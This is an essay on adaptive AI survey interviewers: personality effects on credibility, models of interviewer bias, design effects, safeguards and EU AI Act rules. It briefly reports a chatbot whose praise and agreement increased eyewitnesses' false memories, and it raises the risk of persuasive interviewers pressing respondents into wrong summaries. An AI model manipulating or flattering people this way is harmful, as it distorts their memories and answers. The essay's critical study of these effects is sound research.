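A respondent is probably more likely to accept a suggestion from an interviewer that seems credible, and credibility may depend on personality. *Understanding the Effects of Conversational Agent Personality* (Byeon, Oh and Hsieh, 2026), a University of Washington study of 190 people, tested whether it does. GPT-4 answered three questions, about sights in Iceland, a spaghetti recipe and the plot of a film, then rewrote each answer as someone high or low in one Big Five trait would. People read screenshots of the answers and rated the information's credibility from 1 to 7.

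| Trait | High | Low |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 5.57 | 3.85 |
| Agreeableness | 4.83 | 3.81 |
| Extraversion | 4.71 | 5.34 |
| Neuroticism | 4.58 | 5.20 |
| Openness | 4.87 | 5.06 |

All of these differences except the one for openness were statistically significant. The extraversion result surprised the researchers, who had expected outgoing chatbots to seem more credible. It is also the least certain of the four, because in a second analysis, which used people's own ratings of all five traits together, the effect of extraversion was small and no longer significant (p = 0.06).

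In the comparison for conscientiousness, the answers differed in content as well as manner. The highly conscientious recipe gave exact quantities and timings, while the other version said to boil the spaghetti until "it's not crunchy", so people were right to find the first more reliable. The conscientious answers were also longer, averaging 208 words against 141. Byeon and colleagues controlled for length in their second analysis, but this doesn't fully control for information, because a short answer can contain more of it than a long one.

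If the other results hold in conversation, making an interviewer warmer by raising its agreeableness would make it more believable, while doing so by raising its extraversion might make it less believable. Added credibility helps when the interviewer correctly explains what the survey counts as a late bus, but it could do harm when the interviewer summarises an answer wrongly and the respondent has to decide whether to object. This study can't show whether that harm occurs, because its participants never talked to a chatbot or answered questions about themselves.

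None of these experiments tested whether changing an interviewer's traits during the conversation adds to its influence. The robbery chatbot praised people throughout, and the political interviewer used the same prompt for everyone. GPT-4o changed its position in the debates, but nobody varied its personality. An interviewer that becomes warm just before an important question might influence the answer more than one that was warm from the start, or it might make people suspicious. If the change in manner added an effect half as large as the immigration interview's, a study would need about 1,900 people in each of two groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it.

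## How adapting to each respondent can bias an interview's results

An interviewer that behaves the same way with everyone may influence all respondents about equally, in which case comparisons between groups can still be right. An adaptive interviewer behaves differently with outgoing and quiet people, so its influence can look like a difference of opinion between the two groups. But adapting can also remove a false difference that a fixed interviewer would create. Which happens depends on how the interviewer's manner affects answers.

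### Two models with opposite conclusions

In this invented example, the bus survey asks people to rate, from 0 to 10, how much late buses disrupt their lives. Group A is quiet commuters, and the commuters in group B are one unit more extraverted. Both groups would truthfully answer 5. A fixed interviewer keeps to group A's level of extraversion with everyone. An adaptive interviewer does the same with group A but becomes more extraverted with group B.

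In the direct-effect model, an outgoing interviewer leads anyone to state a problem more strongly:

answer = true opinion + 0.5 × (interviewer's extraversion − group A's extraversion)

If the adaptive interviewer moves 0.8 units towards group B, that group's answers rise by 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

In the mismatch model, people play down their troubles when the interviewer is unlike them:

answer = true opinion − 0.4 × (distance between the interviewer's extraversion and the respondent's)

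The fixed interviewer is one unit away from group B, so that group's answers fall by 0.4. A fully adaptive interviewer moves one unit to match group B.

| Model and interviewer | Group A | Group B | Reported gap (B − A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct effect, fixed | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0 |
| Direct effect, adaptive | 5.0 | 5.4 | 0.4 |
| Mismatch, fixed | 5.0 | 4.6 | −0.4 |
| Mismatch, fully adaptive | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0 |

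The fixed interviewer measures the gap correctly in the direct-effect model, and the adaptive interviewer measures it correctly in the mismatch model. But in both models the adaptive gap is 0.4 larger than the fixed gap, so a researcher who runs both interviews and finds this difference can't tell which result is correct.

The researcher doesn't know the true opinions either. Suppose the fixed interview finds no gap and the adaptive one finds a gap of 0.4. If the direct-effect model is right, the two groups agree and the adaptive interviewer created the gap. If the mismatch model is right, late buses disrupt the outgoing commuters' lives more, and the fixed interviewer hid that difference.

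The amount of adaptation is 0.8 units in one model and 1 unit in the other. Looking up the actual amount wouldn't show the researcher which model is right, because the size of the mismatch effect is also unknown. If the interviewer adapts by 0.8 units and each unit of mismatch lowers answers by 0.5, the mismatch model gives gaps of −0.5 and −0.1, which again differ by 0.4.

### Trying several styles on each group

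The comparison fails because group A gets the same interviewing style in both interviews. It doesn't show how quiet commuters respond to an outgoing interviewer, which is where the models' predictions differ. To find out, a researcher could measure extraversion with a questionnaire beforehand, then randomly assign people within each group to one of several fixed styles. The table shows the average answers each model predicts.

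| Interviewer's style | Direct effect: A | Direct effect: B | Mismatch: A | Mismatch: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unit quieter than A | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Matches A | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.6 |
| Matches B | 5.5 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 5.0 |
| One unit more outgoing than B | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 4.6 |

Under the direct-effect model, both groups' answers rise as the interviewer becomes more outgoing, whereas under the mismatch model, each group's answers peak when the interviewer resembles that group.

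Both effects could also occur at once. Suppose switching from group A's matching style to group B's lowers group A's answers by 0.1 and raises group B's by 0.9. The direct effect is the average of the two changes, (−0.1 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.4 per unit. The mismatch effect is half their difference, (0.9 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.5 per unit. This calculation assumes that both effects are equally strong in the two groups. The two more extreme styles help check whether the effects grow steadily with distance.

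The experiment would be affordable. If answers have a standard deviation of 2 points, a researcher would need about 200 people for each combination of group and style, or 800 in total for the two middle styles, to have an 80 percent chance of telling these two models apart. Real effects may be smaller, and a questionnaire that often puts people in the wrong group would make the difference between the groups look smaller.

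*Skin-Deep Bias* (2026) used a similar design to study appearance. Participants in a simulated job interview met an AI interviewer whose avatar was randomly assigned to match or not match their ethnicity and, separately, their gender. The experiment measured how participants perceived the interview, but a survey researcher would also need to measure their answers.

*Mic Drop or Data Flop?* points out that an AI interviewer could also choose its voice to suit each respondent's demographics, which nobody had tested when the review appeared in 2025. If older and younger people heard different voices, a difference between their answers could come from the voices.

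### Checking answers against records

Random assignment shows how answers change with style, but not which answers are true. For example, the peaks in the mismatch model could equally mean that people hold back with an interviewer unlike them or that they exaggerate to one like them. Comparing their answers with independent records can show which is happening.

West, Conrad and colleagues compared standardised and conversational interviewing in a national sample of employed people drawn from official records. They randomly assigned the people to interviewers, and each interviewer to one of the two styles. The interviewers asked difficult factual questions face to face, and the researchers compared the answers with the official values.

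This design also separates two ways interviewers can differ. They may persuade different kinds of people to take part, or they may get more or less accurate answers from the same kind of people. West and colleagues found that differences in accuracy tended to matter more in both styles.

A test of an adaptive interviewer could copy this design by comparing warm, brisk and adaptive versions and checking answers against the bus operator's location data. Respondents may have to agree to let researchers link such records to their answers, and those who refuse may differ from those who agree. Opinions can't be checked against records, so researchers could only assume that a style that makes people overstate how often the bus is late also makes them overstate how much they mind.

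### The classic design effect

Interviewers were a source of error long before AI. *The Past, Present, and Future of Research on Interviewer Effects* (Olson, Smyth and colleagues, 2020) divides this error into bias, which moves the average answer away from the truth, and variance, which makes an estimate less precise because answers collected by the same interviewer tend to resemble each other.

The usual measure of the loss of precision is the design effect:

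design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the average number of interviews per interviewer, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between answers that the same interviewer collected. If each interviewer conducts 50 interviews and ρ is 0.02, the design effect is

1 + (50 − 1) × 0.02 = 1.98

The variance of the average answer is therefore almost double what it would be if interviewers had no effect. Its standard error, the square root of the variance, rises by about 40 percent. A survey of 1,000 people with 20 such interviewers is as precise as a survey of about 505 people without interviewer effects.

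According to Olson and colleagues, ρ ranges from about 0.001 to 0.20 or more, with a median typically below 0.02. Even a small ρ matters when each interviewer conducts many interviews. Schnell et al. (2005), in *Separating interviewer and sampling point effects*, warn that researchers who ignore the design effect will underestimate their standard errors, in regressions as well as simple averages.

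Strict rules don't eliminate the problem. *Collaborative Research*, a project description from the University of Michigan, notes that answers in standardised interviews still vary by interviewer, even when each interviewer gets a random share of the sample.

*Can conversational interviewing improve survey response quality without increasing interviewer effects?* (West, Conrad and colleagues, 2018) found that, in a national face-to-face survey, conversational interviewing improved answers without increasing ρ often or by much, even though interviewers choose their own explanations. The increases that did occur were too small to cancel the benefit of lower bias. Like the earlier evidence for conversational interviewing, this is evidence for adapting explanations, not for adapting warmth or extraversion.

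### Why one AI interviewer can hide its bias

If a single AI interviews everyone, a researcher has no second interviewer to compare it with. The answers may show no sign of an interviewer effect, but only because every respondent had the same interviewer.

If AI interviewers differed from each other as much as human ones do when ρ is 0.02, a typical interviewer would shift answers by √0.02, or about 0.14, standard deviations. On the bus question, which has a standard deviation of 2 points, that is 0.28 points.

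With 20 human interviewers, upward and downward shifts partly cancel, so the typical error in the overall average is only 0.14 / √20, or about 0.03 standard deviations. Researchers can also compare the interviewers' averages to identify interviewers with unusual effects, which *The anchoring method* mentions as one reason to estimate interviewer variance.

With one AI interviewer, the likely bias stays at 0.14 standard deviations however many people it interviews. The ordinary standard error for 1,000 people would be about 0.03 standard deviations, less than a quarter of that bias, so the result would look far more precise than it is. With m = 1,000, the formula gives a design effect of 20.98, which would make the survey about as precise as one with 48 people. But a researcher can't estimate ρ from a single interviewer, so they wouldn't know that the standard error was too small.

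Human interviewers can share a bias too. If all 20 sounded sympathetic about late buses, they might raise the answers by the same amount. Comparing the interviewers wouldn't reveal this, because variance between them reflects only the influences that differ.

A researcher could recover some of this information by randomly assigning respondents to several AI interviewers built from different models and prompts. Five interviewers would give only a rough estimate of how much interviewers vary, and models with similar training may have the same habits. A large disagreement between the interviewers would still be a useful warning.

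When human interviewers get respondents at random, quiet and outgoing people meet roughly the same mixture of interviewers. The interviewers' personalities add noise to a comparison between the two groups, but they don't systematically favour either one. An adaptive interviewer in effect gives outgoing people an outgoing interviewer and quiet people a quiet one. In the direct-effect model, this produces a false gap between the groups instead of noise, and a larger sample only makes that gap look more certain.

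### Safeguards and what they cost

The most basic safeguard is to log, for every turn, the program's estimate of the respondent, the traits it chose, its reply and the model version. *Evidence-Traceable Dynamic Interviewer Architecture for Expertise-Adaptive Qualitative Interviews Using Local LLMs* describes an interviewer whose developers also keep a registry of why each important rule is in the system prompt. This would help a reviewer judge whether a rule about manner had a good reason.

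Raters still need to check some of the replies against the log. Researchers also can't tell from the log what caused an answer, because the program chose each state in response to the respondent. A little randomness would help. If an interviewer drew each state at random from known probabilities, as Herr Schneider's state machine already does, and logged those probabilities, researchers could compare respondents who had an equal chance of a warm reply but did not all receive one. However, some respondents would get a manner the program had rated as wrong for them. A log of personality estimates is also sensitive, so researchers would have to protect it.

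A comparison group with a fixed style shows whether adaptation changes the results at all, but it can require many respondents. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 points between the fixed gap and the adaptive gap, a researcher would need about 780 people in each combination of group and interviewer, or about 3,100 in total. Even then, the researcher would know only that the two interviews gave different results. The experiment with randomised styles would often be a better use of the same respondents.

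Developers can also limit which traits change and by how much. They might let an interviewer become briefer with someone in a hurry but keep its assertiveness fixed, since an assertive interviewer may get people to agree with a wrong summary. The right limit depends on whether the direct-effect model or the mismatch model is true. If the interviewer can change its extraversion by at most 0.2 units, the false gap in the direct-effect model falls from 0.4 to 0.1. In the mismatch model, the same limit leaves a false gap of −0.32, which full adaptation would remove. A less restrictive option is to let the interviewer's manner vary during small talk and hold it constant for the questions that researchers plan to compare, although the effect of earlier warmth may persist.

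The interviewer's feedback needs its own rule, because the chatbot that praised and agreed with eyewitnesses increased their false memories. Olson and colleagues report that standardised interviewers commonly acknowledge adequate answers. An adaptive interviewer could greet respondents warmly and still respond to every rating with "Thank you, I've noted that."

Researchers can monitor this automatically with Ivey and colleagues' evaluation suite, in which a model judge classifies each of the interviewer's remarks by whether it is leading, unclear or supportive. Counting these separately for quiet and outgoing respondents would show whether one group got more encouragement. Ivey and colleagues intend the counts to describe an interview, not to prescribe one ideal style, so each survey would have to set its own limits. People may also say less about a painful subject to an interviewer that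 gives only neutral feedback.

Finally, researchers can tell respondents that the interviewer's manner adapts. A notice might read, "This AI may become more or less chatty depending on your answers. You can ask it to keep one style." The Turku researchers told participants about the study's purpose, data handling, confidentiality and the right to withdraw. Their list of disclosures doesn't include the program's rating of each person's expertise, which a participant might well want to know about.

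Such a notice could change the results. Some people may become suspicious of every friendly remark, and those who choose a fixed style may differ from those who don't. A researcher could measure this effect by giving a random half of respondents the notice before the interview and the other half an explanation after it, if an ethics committee agreed to the delay.

### What European Union law covers

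The European Union's AI Act has rules on manipulation, on inferring emotions and on AI in hiring, with different dates of application. Its ban on harmful manipulation has applied since 2 February 2025. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* list four conditions, all of which must hold:

- Someone puts the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
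- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- The resulting decision causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

The ban can apply even if no human intended the system to manipulate anyone. The Commission cites, for example, a system that uses personal data to tailor highly persuasive messages that cause significant harm. An adaptive interviewer doesn't meet the four conditions just by shifting an opinion score by 0.4 points, but it might if it used a respondent's apparent loneliness to talk them into a ruinous purchase.

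The ban on inferring emotions applies from the same date but covers only workplaces and educational institutions, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. The Commission interprets "workplace" as including job candidates. It also interprets the ban as covering only inferences from biometric data, such as facial expressions, voice or typing rhythm. The table applies this interpretation to some possible interviewers.

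| What the interviewer does | Covered by the ban? |
|---|---|
| Infers a job candidate's anger from their voice | Yes |
| Infers a job candidate's anxiety from their typing rhythm | Yes |
| Infers a job candidate's anxiety only from the words they write | No |
| Infers a customer's impatience from their voice | No |

Outside workplaces and education, the Commission classes emotion recognition from biometric data as high-risk, which brings extra duties. The AI Act's examples of emotions include happiness, anger and embarrassment but no lasting traits such as extraversion, though the list is not exhaustive. A company that breaks either ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice makes the final interpretation (European Commission, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited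 artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025).

The EU AI Act's transparency rules have applied since 2 August 2026. According to CADE's *European Commission publishes guidance on AI Act transparency requirements*, providers must design certain systems so that people know they are dealing with an AI, and organisations must tell people when they are exposed to emotion recognition. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that an AI need not be disclosed when it is obviously an AI. Another firm, Covington, explains that the information must be clear and given no later than the first interaction. Telling respondents that the interviewer adapts its manner would disclose more than telling them it is an AI.

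The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists AI tools for employment as high-risk and gives CV-sorting software as an example. An AI that interviews and assesses job candidates would probably be high-risk too. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, set 2 December 2027 as the date the rules for high-risk tools of this kind begin to apply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, attributes the postponement partly to delays in preparing technical standards. High-risk systems already in use before 2 December 2027 are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.
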